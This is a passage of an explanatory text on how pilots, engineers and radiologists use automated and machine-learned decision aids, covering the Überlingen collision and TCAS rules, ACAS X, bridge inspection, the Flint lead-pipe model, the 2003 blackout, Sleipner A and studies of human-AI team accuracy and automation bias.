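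The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from a centre in Zurich. Two controllers were on the night shift, but one had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years, so the other was covering two screens and two radio frequencies. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for maintenance, which removed the visual warning of conflicting flight paths, and they had switched off the main telephone system. The backup telephone had a fault, so the controller lost time trying to reach Friedrichshafen airport about a late-arriving Airbus. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning about the two aircraft roughly two minutes before the collision and tried to call Zurich, but could not get through.

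At 21:34:42 UTC, with the aircraft just under 10 miles apart, both crews heard the traffic advisory. The Tupolev's crew had been watching the Boeing on their display for more than a minute. Seven seconds later the Zurich controller, who had only just noticed the conflict, told the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The captain ordered a descent, and at 21:34:56 the pilot flying pushed the control column forward. In the same second the Tupolev received a resolution advisory to climb, and the Boeing received one to descend.

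The Tupolev's captain was an instructor supervising a second commander, who was flying. A copilot with no official role on the flight sat behind them and objected, "It says climb." The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "Descend?" At 21:35:03 the controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, repeated his instruction to descend, and this time the captain accepted it over the radio. The controller then said the other aircraft was at the Tupolev's two o'clock position, but it was at ten o'clock, on the other side.

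The Boeing's copilot had gone to the lavatory just before the first alert, so the captain was alone at the controls. He followed his advisory, and when it changed to "increase descent" fourteen seconds later, he descended faster. At 21:35:19 the crew reported a "TCAS descent" to Zurich, but the controller was dealing with the Airbus and did not hear them. He had seen the Tupolev start down and thought he had solved the problem.

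The two aircraft were now both descending, less than 100 feet apart in height. At 21:35:24 the Tupolev's advisory strengthened to "increase climb", and the copilot pointed out again that the advisory was to climb. Eight seconds later, at 34,890 feet, the Boeing's tail cut into the Tupolev's left wing and fuselage. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

### What the investigators found

The controller's instruction or the TCAS advisory alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have kept the aircraft apart if TCAS had not reacted. It also assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have followed the advisory to climb if the controller had not spoken first. The advisory came seven seconds after the controller's instruction, and by then the crew had settled on a plan.

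The investigators named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending against their advisory. The investigators also identified underlying problems in Skyguide's night staffing and in the international rules on collision avoidance, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, and lawsuits followed.

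The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory. It also said that visual lookout and correctly following air traffic control instructions were the most important means of avoiding a collision, and that TCAS was an additional instrument. The captain therefore broke one rule in his manual by following another. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first. A technical annex published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. But ICAO's flight procedures, which pilots were more likely to see, allowed them to use "their best judgement and full authority".

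The investigators could not establish why the Tupolev pilot followed the controller instead of the TCAS advisory. He may have generally trusted air traffic control more, or doubted that an advisory allowed him to disobey the controller. He may also not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. Knowing this would have made the danger of descending obvious. All the Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course, but they had never practised responding to advisories in a simulator because the available simulators lacked the equipment. According to their airline, they had never received a real advisory either. The Boeing's pilots had practised in a simulator, the captain only a week before.

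The Tupolev's commander had spotted the Boeing from about 10 miles away, but the aircraft were closing at more than 700 knots in the dark, and the BFU judged that neither crew could have avoided the other by sight. The BFU thought it right in principle to give the pilot the final decision, but added that the pilot has no better basis for it than TCAS can give. This is a strong argument for obeying an advisory in a coordinated encounter, provided the transponders report the right altitudes.

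### How the rule and the software changed

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller says before, during or after it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The final report asked for one clear procedure, worded the same way in every document. ICAO's procedures now tell pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre the opposite way. A pilot recalls in Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* that American crews had trained that way for years. Controllers must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot has reported responding to an advisory. At Überlingen the controller did not hear the pilots' report, and the investigators recommended developing a way for the aircraft to send advisories to the ground automatically.

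Engineers also changed the software. The version in both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but only if the new direction already had an advantage of more than 100 feet. The Boeing and the Tupolev were descending at nearly the same altitude, so this condition was never met. Version 7.1, which the standards body approved in 2008, detects this situation and can reverse one of the advisories. A near collision over Japan in 2001, in which a crew also flew against an advisory, also prompted the change.

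Version 7.1 also fixed an advisory that some pilots misunderstood. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly, but the FAA reports that some pilots climbed or descended faster. The designers replaced it with "level off, level off". Pilots had also not followed most advisories that told a descending aircraft to climb, or a climbing one to descend, so an earlier version changed how the software handles these encounters. In many of them, it now first tells the crew to level off, which they were probably about to do anyway. A rule of immediate obedience works better when the instructions are easy to understand and not too surprising.

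### ACAS X and the lookup table

ACAS X, a successor to TCAS II, gives crews the same kinds of advisory but produces them differently. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the American regulator, and standards for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, came out in 2018. For TCAS II, engineers chose the thresholds and special cases themselves, tested them, and revised them when they found problems. For ACAS X, they wrote a probabilistic model of how two aircraft might move from one second to the next. They then assigned a small penalty to issuing an advisory, a somewhat larger one to reversing it, and a far larger one to a near collision. A computer used the model to work out which advisory had the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

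For the vertical advisories, a "situation" consists of the height difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time to closest approach, and the advisory already on display. The expected cost J of choosing advisory a in situation s is:

J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best choice from there on. Using a method called dynamic programming, the computer starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have nearly collided, and works backwards a second at a time.

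Some invented numbers show how the system weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a climb advisory a penalty of 100. Early in an encounter, the chance of a near collision might be 0.5% if the pilot waits and 0.1% if the pilot climbs now. Ignoring the penalty for any later advisory, the expected penalty is 50 points for waiting and 10 + 100 = 110 for climbing, so the system stays silent. If ten seconds later the chances are 3% and 0.5%, the expected penalty is 300 points for waiting and 150 for climbing, so the system issues the advisory. This method doesn't need an alert threshold in seconds, but someone has to decide how much worse a near collision is than a climb advisory, which in this example is a hundred times.

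The aircraft carries the results in a table. In flight, the system uses imperfect measurements to estimate how likely each situation is, looks up the penalty for each advisory in the likely ones, and picks the advisory with the lowest average penalty. ACAS X is not a machine-learned tool in the usual sense, since nobody fitted its advice to labelled examples, but nobody wrote its rules by hand either.

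If a certifier asks why TCAS II ordered a climb, an engineer can trace the answer through the thresholds, though this may take a while because the logic has so many special conditions. ACAS X orders a climb because climbing has the lowest number in its table. That number depends on a model of aircraft motion and a list of costs, and adjusting one cost can change the advice in encounters that nobody was thinking about. Certifiers can still examine the table, which does not change in flight, by running millions of simulated encounters through it or trying to prove things about it. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues worked out mathematically when an advisory is safe, compared this with a version of ACAS X then in development, and found cases in which the two disagreed.

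Because the tables are large, some researchers have built prototype neural networks to replace them. Kyle Julian and colleagues showed in 2016 that networks could reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, a version for drones, in about a thousandth of the memory. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that these networks had some of the safety properties they checked, and found inputs for which the networks violated others.

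The change makes little difference to pilots, who hear the same "climb, climb" and have no time to follow TCAS II's arithmetic either. It matters more that they know what kind of information goes into an advisory, and above all that the other aircraft is probably receiving the opposite one.

### Machine-learned aids in the cockpit

Airlines use many automated tools that warn or advise pilots, and almost all of them are conventional software. Airbus's runway overrun protection, in airline service for more than a decade, uses the aircraft's speed, position and braking to predict where it will stop, and warns the crew if the runway is too short. Machine-learned tools for similar jobs exist, but as of late 2026 none of those described here appears to be certified for airline use. Regulators are still working out how to approve software whose rules come from data.

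Runway recognition has gone furthest in flight trials. A neural network finds the runway in video from a forward-facing camera, and software uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the landing path from the runway's outline. This could help at airports without radio landing aids, or if satellite signals fail. Airbus flew more than 500 test flights for a demonstration project called ATTOL, most of them to collect video, and in 2020 completed automatic take-offs and landings with image recognition on an A350. European and American regulators used a prototype of a similar landing aid for small aircraft, developed by the Swiss company Daedalean, as a case study in how to certify neural networks.

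Debora Gil and colleagues (2022) built *E-Pilots*, a neural network that predicts a hard landing early enough for the crew to abandon the approach and go around. In tests on recordings from 58,177 commercial flights, it had an average sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 74% at the point where the crew must decide. It is a prototype with a serious false-alarm problem. If one approach in a hundred would end in a hard landing, the tool would give about 266 warnings in 1,000 approaches, and only eight or nine would be right. Going around is safe and routine, but it uses fuel and adds to traffic, and no airline could accept it on a quarter of its flights. Needless advisories from TCAS II are tolerable because crews rarely get them.

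Pilots have more time to consider advice on diversions. If a passenger falls ill or the weather closes the destination, they may have several minutes to compare airports by distance, weather, runway length and medical care. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators certified for a light aircraft in 2020, uses conventional software to choose an airport and land there if the pilot is incapacitated. Airbus tested automatic emergency diversion on an A350 in DragonFly, a research project announced in 2023. Both systems take over from pilots who cannot act. The machine-learned tools that advise working pilots on diversions are prototypes.

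For *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zelun Tony Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed professional pilots two rough prototypes and asked what they would want from a decision tool. One prototype ranked airports by criteria the pilot had chosen, and the other only drew attention to facts the pilot should know. The pilots would not have trusted either blindly. But they also rejected the idea, common among designers, that the tool should prompt them to consider how far to trust it at the moment of decision. They wanted to understand it beforehand, be able to steer it, and have its help throughout the flight, starting well before anyone had to choose an airport.

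The two views are easier to reconcile in a cockpit than they might seem. Pilots also work through questions about trusting TCAS in the classroom and simulator, so they don't have to settle them with 35 seconds left before a possible collision. A diversion allows some discussion, but the crew are still flying the aircraft and talking to controllers while they decide. The interviews recorded pilots' opinions of sketches, so they can't show how the same pilots would behave with a working tool.

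In a later study, published in 2024, Zhang's group tested working decision support with 32 professional pilots in realistic diversion scenarios. They compared a system that recommended airports with one that continuously showed relevant information during the flight. The continuous information helped pilots think about matters outside the system's limits, and pilots who had both the information and recommendations decided faster. Based on the pilots' comments, the researchers concluded that designers should focus less on recommending an airport and more on helping crews gather information quickly.

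## How do infrastructure engineers use tools that predict failures?

An engineer who leaves a water main in the ground because a model ranked it as low risk may wait thirty years to find out whether that was the right decision, and will probably have left the job by then. By comparison, a pilot who follows a resolution advisory finds out within a minute whether the two aircraft missed each other.

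Engineers also have few failures to learn from. The United States has more than 600,000 highway bridges, and only a small number collapse in any year, mostly because of floods or collisions. A company can train software on thousands of mammograms from women who had cancer, but nobody has thousands of recordings of bridges about to collapse. Records from one bridge may be a poor guide to another, because bridges differ in span, soil, traffic load and repair history.

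Engineers can calculate from physical laws how much load a beam will carry or how much current a line can take before it overheats, which is a kind of model that clinicians mostly lack. A physical model needs correct assumptions about materials, loads and shapes, but no examples of failure. A learned model needs examples, but it can pick up patterns that nobody has an equation for. The two kinds tend to go wrong for different reasons, so an engineer who has both can check one against the other.

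### Cracks in bridges

American inspectors normally visit a bridge every two years and rate its deck (the part that carries the road), its superstructure (the beams under the deck) and its substructure (the piers and abutments) on a scale from 0 to 9. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) tested how consistent these ratings are by having 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies examine the same bridges, and published the results in *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001).

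On average, the inspectors gave each part of a bridge between four and five different ratings. FHWA estimated that 68% of ratings fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If so, two inspectors who rate the same part will differ by at least two points about three times in ten. The inspectors also avoided the ends of the scale, rating good parts too low and bad parts too high.

The inspectors did worse when FHWA asked them to look closely for particular defects. In more than 300 inspections of welded details with small cracks, they correctly identified a crack 12 times, and seven people accounted for all 12. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. Twenty-two teams also searched a concrete deck for delamination, where layers separate below the surface. They mostly did this by dragging a chain across the deck and listening. About 19% of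 the deck had delaminated, and only five teams came within five percentage points of that figure (six, according to a later FHWA summary).

Developers train crack-detection software on photographs in which people have marked the cracks. The software then labels each pixel of a new photograph as crack or not crack. If the photograph's scale is known, it can also estimate a crack's length and width. Inspectors can take the photographs from the ground, from a lift or with a drone. Caltrans, California's transport department, describes a two-step method in which the inspector uses still images to find areas that may have cracks or corrosion, then runs a second program on video of those areas for a more precise result.

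Recent field projects have mostly reported how practical the tools are. Iowa State University (2025) found that drones flown closer to a bridge produced images in which the software could detect smaller defects, and that preprogrammed flight paths gave better 3D models than manual flying. In *InspectAR*, Gabbard and Sarlo (2025) describe a headset application they built to display notes and measurements over the inspector's view of the bridge. After tests with professional inspectors, they judged the automated crack measurement valuable for working at a distance but had reservations about its usability. *Leveraging AI and remote sensor technology in transportation infrastructure management* reports that an engineering firm's methods, which include AI-assisted defect detection, saved over 30% of inspection hours, but that figure covers a whole package of digital tools, so the software's share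 is unclear.

Results like these can't be compared with the 12 cracks found in 2001. *Bridge Inspection Support Framework Incorporating Human Reliability* gives the closest result, reporting that its software rarely missed a continuous crack in a set of test images and that most of its false alarms were short segments. It proposes using the software to direct inspectors' attention, so that they spend less time searching and more time checking. That is sensible, since the inspectors in 2001 barely looked at many of the welds. But the test images contain only cracks that someone could see in a photograph, and paint or rust may hide a fine weld crack. A fair comparison would repeat the 2001 experiment on bridges with known cracks, with some inspectors using the software and others not.

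Variation in inspectors' ratings also affects how developers can train and test these tools. *Machine-Aided Bridge Deck Crack Condition State Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence* proposes software that helps inspectors grade the condition of cracks in a bridge deck. If developers treat one inspector's grade as the correct answer, such a tool could be right and still score badly, because another inspector would often have graded the crack differently.

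### Sensors that track vibration

Some large bridges carry accelerometers, which measure how the structure shakes under wind and traffic. Software works out the structure's natural frequencies from these readings. For a simple structure, the natural frequency is

f = (1 ÷ 2π) × √(k ÷ m)

where k is the stiffness and m the mass. Damage makes a structure less stiff, so the frequency falls. A 10% loss of stiffness lowers it by about 5%.

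That is a small change, and weather can produce one just as large. In the 1990s, researchers found that the lowest natural frequency of the Alamosa Canyon Bridge in New Mexico varied by about 5% over a day as the sun warmed the deck unevenly. A single cracked beam may reduce a whole bridge's stiffness by much less than 10%, so temperature changes can easily hide the damage.

Engineers record a bridge's vibrations for a year or so and fit a model of how its frequencies change with temperature and traffic. The software then subtracts the expected changes and alerts an engineer if what remains is unusually large. This suits a field with few failures because the model doesn't need examples of failure to learn what is normal. But if the bridge already had a crack when recording began, the model will treat the crack's effects as normal.

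The low base rate of serious damage is a bigger problem. Suppose a system wrongly raises an alert on 1% of days (a specificity of 99%) and a bridge develops serious damage once in fifty years. The engineer would get more than 180 false alerts for each true one. An alert also rarely identifies what is wrong or where, so someone usually has to inspect the bridge. Monitoring makes most sense for bridges that engineers already have reason to worry about, where serious damage is more likely.

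### Water mains

Water mains break often enough for a utility to fit a model to its own records. A 2023 survey by Utah State University found about 11 breaks a year for every 100 miles of main in the United States and Canada. At that rate, if a utility divides its network into 500-foot lengths, about 1% of them will break in a given year.

Suppose a water utility has 10,000 lengths of pipe, 100 of which will break this year, and enough money to replace 100. If it picked at random, it would replace one of the pipes about to break, on average. If the model's top 100 includes ten of them, the model has done ten times better than chance, yet the other 90 would have lasted the year. A sepsis alert with a 10% positive predictive value wastes a lot of staff time, but the same figure is quite good for the utility, because many of those 90 pipes would have broken later.

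The ranking covers only how likely a main is to break, so the engineer also has to consider the damage a break would do. A main beneath a hospital might have a 2% chance of breaking in a year and $2 million of likely damage, for an expected cost of $40,000 a year. A main under a field with an 8% chance and $50,000 of damage has an expected cost of only $4,000. The engineer may also move a pipe up the list because the city is about to resurface the road above it.

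A utility can test a ranking by fitting the model to breaks up to, say, 2020 and counting how many later breaks were in pipes ranked near the top. Once it starts replacing pipes based on the ranking, though, it never learns which of those pipes would have broken, and this skews the records used to fit the next model.

### Lead pipes in Flint

Engineers in Flint, Michigan, could check a prediction about a pipe right away, because a crew could dig a hole and look. In April 2014 a state-appointed manager switched the city's water supply to the Flint River to save money, and officials failed to treat the water to prevent corrosion. Lead leached into the water from the service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the main. By 2016 the city had money to replace these lines but didn't know which ones contained lead.

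Staff found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps, but these records were unreliable. Crews checked 1,489 lines that the records listed as copper, and about a quarter contained lead, galvanised steel (which the city also counted as hazardous) or something else, according to *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built a machine-learning model to predict what each home's line was made of.

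The model's inputs were the age, value, location and other features of each property, the old city records, water tests, and more than 3,000 inspections of the part of the line visible inside the house. The first stage used gradient-boosted trees, as did the second Epic sepsis model. The second stage adjusted the estimates for each voting precinct, moving those for precincts with few excavations towards the city-wide average. The output was the probability that a home's line was hazardous.

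The researchers designed the model to work in a loop:

1. The model estimates a probability for every home whose line nobody has seen.
2. Crews inspect a sample of homes with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it out of a small hole. This cost as little as $250, against at least $2,500 for a full excavation.
3. The researchers add the results and refit the model.
4. Crews replace lines at the homes with the highest probabilities, and the researchers add those results too.

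The hydrovac inspections favoured homes where the model's predictions were uncertain, because digging where a prediction was already 99% certain would add very little information. The inspections also corrected a bias in the earlier data. Officials had chosen the first homes because they suspected lead there, and 165 of the first 171 excavations found it. A model trained only on those homes would have predicted lead nearly everywhere. Even so, Abernethy and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the city needed 20,600 to 37,100 replacements, which proved far too many.

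The model was right about 91.6% of the 1,606 homes held back for testing. Abernethy and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 3% and a false-negative rate of 27%, but elsewhere in the paper they give a true-positive rate of 97%, which contradicts the 27%. They probably swapped the two error rates, because about 78% of the lines that crews had checked were hazardous, and at that base rate a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 73% would give an accuracy of about 91.6%. If so, the model missed few hazardous lines but flagged about a quarter of the safe ones.

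Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), reprinted from *The Atlantic*, gives the results for 2017 and 2018. The 2019 figures come from BlueConduit's *MLive* post, which summarises a local news report. The model's developers founded BlueConduit.

| | Homes excavated | Hazardous lines replaced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
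| 2019, up to the report | 3,863 | 1,413 | 37% |
| 2019, homes on the model's list | | | 64% |
| 2019, homes off the list | | | 3% |

At the end of 2017 the city hired AECOM, a large engineering firm, which ran the programme in 2018. Eric Schwartz, one of the developers, had offered the firm a probability for every address, but its project manager said he had only a "heat map" and did not answer five emails from Schwartz. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every ward and dig at every house on the blocks they chose, because residents were asking why a neighbour's pipe had been checked and theirs had not. She also abandoned the hydrovac after crews found that the small holes it dug could miss pieces of lead.

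Part of the fall would have happened anyway, because crews had already removed many of the lead pipes in the worst areas. But many remained in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead. Between January and August 2018, crews excavated 163 homes there and found lead at 156. In the Second Ward, they excavated 1,220 homes and found lead at 46.

Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, give a formula for the cost of these choices. Contractors received $5,000 for replacing a line and $3,000 for an excavation that found a safe one. If a share r of excavations finds a hazardous line, the average cost of each replacement is

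5,000 + 3,000 × (1 ÷ r − 1)

That comes to about $6,300 at the 2017 rate and $22,000 at the 2018 rate. Webb and colleagues also compare the predictions with the results in the five precincts where crews dug most in 2018. By their figures, the model predicted about 300 hazardous lines there and the crews found about 130. The model still overestimated the danger in safe neighbourhoods, but it ranked them in roughly the right order, which is what a crew needs.

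The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, was already suing Flint over its water. In February 2019 the parties agreed that the city would resume using the model and start with a list of up to 5,200 addresses, according to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the deal needed a federal judge's approval, and BlueConduit dates the court-ordered settlement to March. The 2019 figures suggest that almost half of the year's excavations were still at homes not on the list.

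The model's developers have an interest in presenting it favorably, but they acknowledge in the 2018 paper that it influenced where crews inspected much more than which lines they replaced. The 2017 results therefore can't all be credited to the model. The difference between the two groups of homes in 2019 is better evidence, since crews excavated both in the same year.

Weaver also had a reasonable point. AECOM's project manager said that if the city skipped a house, it would have to tell the residents "You'll have to trust a computer model". If 3% of the homes off the list have hazardous pipes, skipping 10,000 of them would leave 300 families with hazardous pipes. The city eventually excavated 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lines, cut and capped 1,380, and found copper at the other 18,950, according to WVPE's *End of the Line* (2026). Crews removed the last known active lead line on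 31 July 2026, and the work cost about $140 million, according to Michigan EGLE's *Governor Whitmer, Mayor Sheldon and state officials mark milestone* (2026). The model was most useful for deciding which homes to excavate first, so that families with lead pipes waited fewer years.

More than 50 American cities now use the company's methods, according to the City of Detroit's *Detroit's lead service line replacement program to use cost-efficient location technology*. Each city still has to dig some holes of its own, because a house's age and value may predict lead differently there.

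### The 2003 blackout

Electricity control rooms rely on older, rule-based alarms. Instruments at substations send voltages, currents and switch positions every few seconds, and software alerts operators when a reading goes outside its limits. A second program, the state estimator, fits the readings to the physical equations of the network so engineers can calculate whether the grid would keep working if it lost another line.

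On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators got no warning that it had failed, and they saw no new alarms, just as they would have on a quiet afternoon. The computers running the software then failed too. Technicians restarted them at 3:08 but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into trees and shut off, each time pushing more current onto the remaining lines. A neighbouring utility had phoned at 2:32 about a brief fault on a line the two companies shared, and more calls followed, but for over an hour FirstEnergy's operators did not realise that their alarms had failed. The regional coordinator could not help much either, because an analyst had switched off the automatic runs of its state estimator to fix a problem and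 forgotten to switch them back on.

Just before 4:06 another major line failed, and the blackout spread through the north-eastern United States and Ontario within minutes. About 50 million people lost power. The American and Canadian task force that investigated concluded that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed might have stopped the blackout from spreading. The operators had the authority to do this but did not know they needed to.

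### Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea, with a concrete base made of 24 hollow cells. Where three cells met, they left a triangular gap that was open to the sea, so water pressed outwards on the walls of the gap. On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to test it. At a depth of about 65 metres, one of these walls failed and water came in faster than the pumps could remove it. The crew escaped, but the base sank and broke apart. The loss was about $700 million.

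The designers had used the finite element method, which divides a structure into small blocks and calculates the forces in each from the laws of physics, with no machine learning. Their blocks were too large and badly shaped around the gaps, so the program underestimated the shear stress in the walls (the stress that tends to slice through them) by about 47%. The steel reinforcement there was also poorly arranged. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at 62 metres, very close to the real depth.

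A short hand calculation could have exposed an error of that size. Seawater at 65 metres exerts a pressure of about 650 kilonewtons per square metre. If a strip of wall is one metre high and, in round numbers, four metres wide, the water pushes on it with 650 × 4 = 2,600 kilonewtons, and each end has to carry half, or 1,300. If the computer's figure for each end is a little over half of 1,300, someone has to explain the difference. The hand calculation ignores a lot of detail and might be wrong by 10 or 20%, but that is accurate enough to catch an error of 47%.

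### A check that doesn't share the tool's mistake

A check is useful only if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as the tool. A second engineer running the same model of Sleipner A would have got the same wrong stress. At FirstEnergy, looking at the alarm screen again could not reveal that the alarms had stopped, but a phone call to a substation could. A control room can also send a test alarm every few minutes, so that operators notice when one doesn't arrive.

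ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), which draws on interviews with 21 people in and around engineering firms, recommends independent verification of AI output and states that licensed engineers remain responsible for their decisions however they use AI. *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, by Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes, studied 17 early-career engineers, one of whom described the duty in similar terms: "Your name goes on the document signed and sealed." Another complained that reviewing AI output took as long as doing the work. That complaint has less weight for a quantity like the force on a wall, which an engineer can check with a rough estimate in a few minutes. There is no such shortcut for a machine-learned pipe ranking, which the engineer has to check by digging.

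Physical inspection can also miss problems. The hydrovac in Flint exposed pipes but still missed pieces of lead. If crack software flags a weld and an inspector sees nothing, the software may be wrong. But inspectors in 2001 missed about 96% of such cracks, so not seeing one is very weak evidence that the weld is sound. Testing the weld with ultrasound or magnetic particles would be a much better check because these methods can reveal cracks too fine to see.

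## Do professionals decide better with a tool than without one?

A professional who checks a tool's result independently can catch its mistakes. To find out whether professionals do this in ordinary work, researchers have to measure the performance of the person alone, the tool alone, and the person using the tool. Many studies don't test the tool alone. They can show that doctors do better with software than without it, which is good for patients, but not how many of the software's correct answers the doctors overruled.

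A professional and a tool can do better together than either alone, because each can catch the other's errors, but only if the professional can tell which answer is right when they disagree. Suppose a radiologist is right about 80 scans out of 100 and a program is right about 90. Both are right on 75 scans and both are wrong on 5, so they disagree on 20, and the program is right on 15 of those. A radiologist who chose correctly whenever they disagreed would score 95. One who guessed would average 85, which is better than working alone but worse than the program. To match the program, the radiologist would have to choose correctly in three out of four disagreements.

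### The pair against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. They compared performance using Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23).

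The averages hide a large split. When the AI was better than the people, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. When the people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46. One set of experiments, with the same kind of online participants and the same interface, shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
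| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the software is wrong. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling a program that can. This is a plausible guess, but the pooled experiments didn't test it directly.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents doing most of the searching, reading and extraction. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. They also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the result applies more to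 general-purpose AI than to narrow tools. Still, such different software produced the same pattern, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how people combine advice with their own judgment.

If the law or good practice requires a doctor to decide, a hospital may reasonably care most about whether doctors decide better with the tool than without it, and on average they do.

### Radiologists and a chest X-ray program

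For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) hired 227 professional radiologists to read past chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw a machine-learning program's estimated probability of each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so they graded the radiologists' answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

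The program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the program's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Access to clinical history cut their average error by 4%. The program's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had already been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

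A perfectly rational reader can always ignore information that doesn't help, so extra information should never make such a reader worse on average. To find out what the radiologists were doing instead, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model:

log-odds with the tool = b × (evidence from the tool) + d × (log-odds without the tool)

A perfect reader would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count only what the tool added to the reader's own information. The radiologists had a d close to 1 but a b well below it, so they gave the program too little weight. They also treated the program's output as independent of what they had already seen, and this second mistake caused the harm. Giving the program too little weight can't explain the harm, because a reader who moves too little in the right direction never ends up with a worse decision than before.

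Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 2 to 1. An AI program responds to the same shadow, and its output alone would also justify 2 to 1. A radiologist who treats the output as new evidence doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the program added nothing beyond the shadow, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, or 67%. A doctor who treats at 75% would treat this patient only because the radiologist counted the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes, from theory, that added information can worsen decisions if people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know.

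Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a hospital would do best by sending most cases to either a radiologist or the program alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the program's output. This result depends on the mistakes radiologists make when they combine the evidence. If they learned to combine it properly, many more cases would go to a radiologist working with the program. The study also used a program from 2019 and measured accuracy by agreement with five experts, who could be wrong.

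Some radiologists gained from the program and others lost. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) tried to predict who would gain, using data on 140 of these radiologists. Years of experience, specialising in chest images and familiarity with AI tools didn't predict this. Contrary to a common belief, weaker readers didn't reliably gain more either. They seem to gain more when researchers measure skill and gain on the same cases, because someone who was unlucky the first time will usually do better the second time, with or without help. The pattern disappeared when Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements.

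### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias means accepting a tool's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s, in research on cockpits with conventional software. In a simulator study they published with colleagues in 1998, 25 airline pilots flew with automated aids that sometimes failed. At one point a message falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments stayed normal. Every pilot who responded shut the engine down, although pilots said afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. About two thirds remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

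Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick ran a simpler flight task with students in 1999. Students with an aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while those without one missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave an instruction that the other gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time. Researchers call the missed events *errors of omission* and the wrong actions *errors of commission*. Both differ from obeying a TCAS advisory, because the pilots and students in these studies had reliable gauges and time to check them.

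Radiologists do the same with mammograms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
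|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
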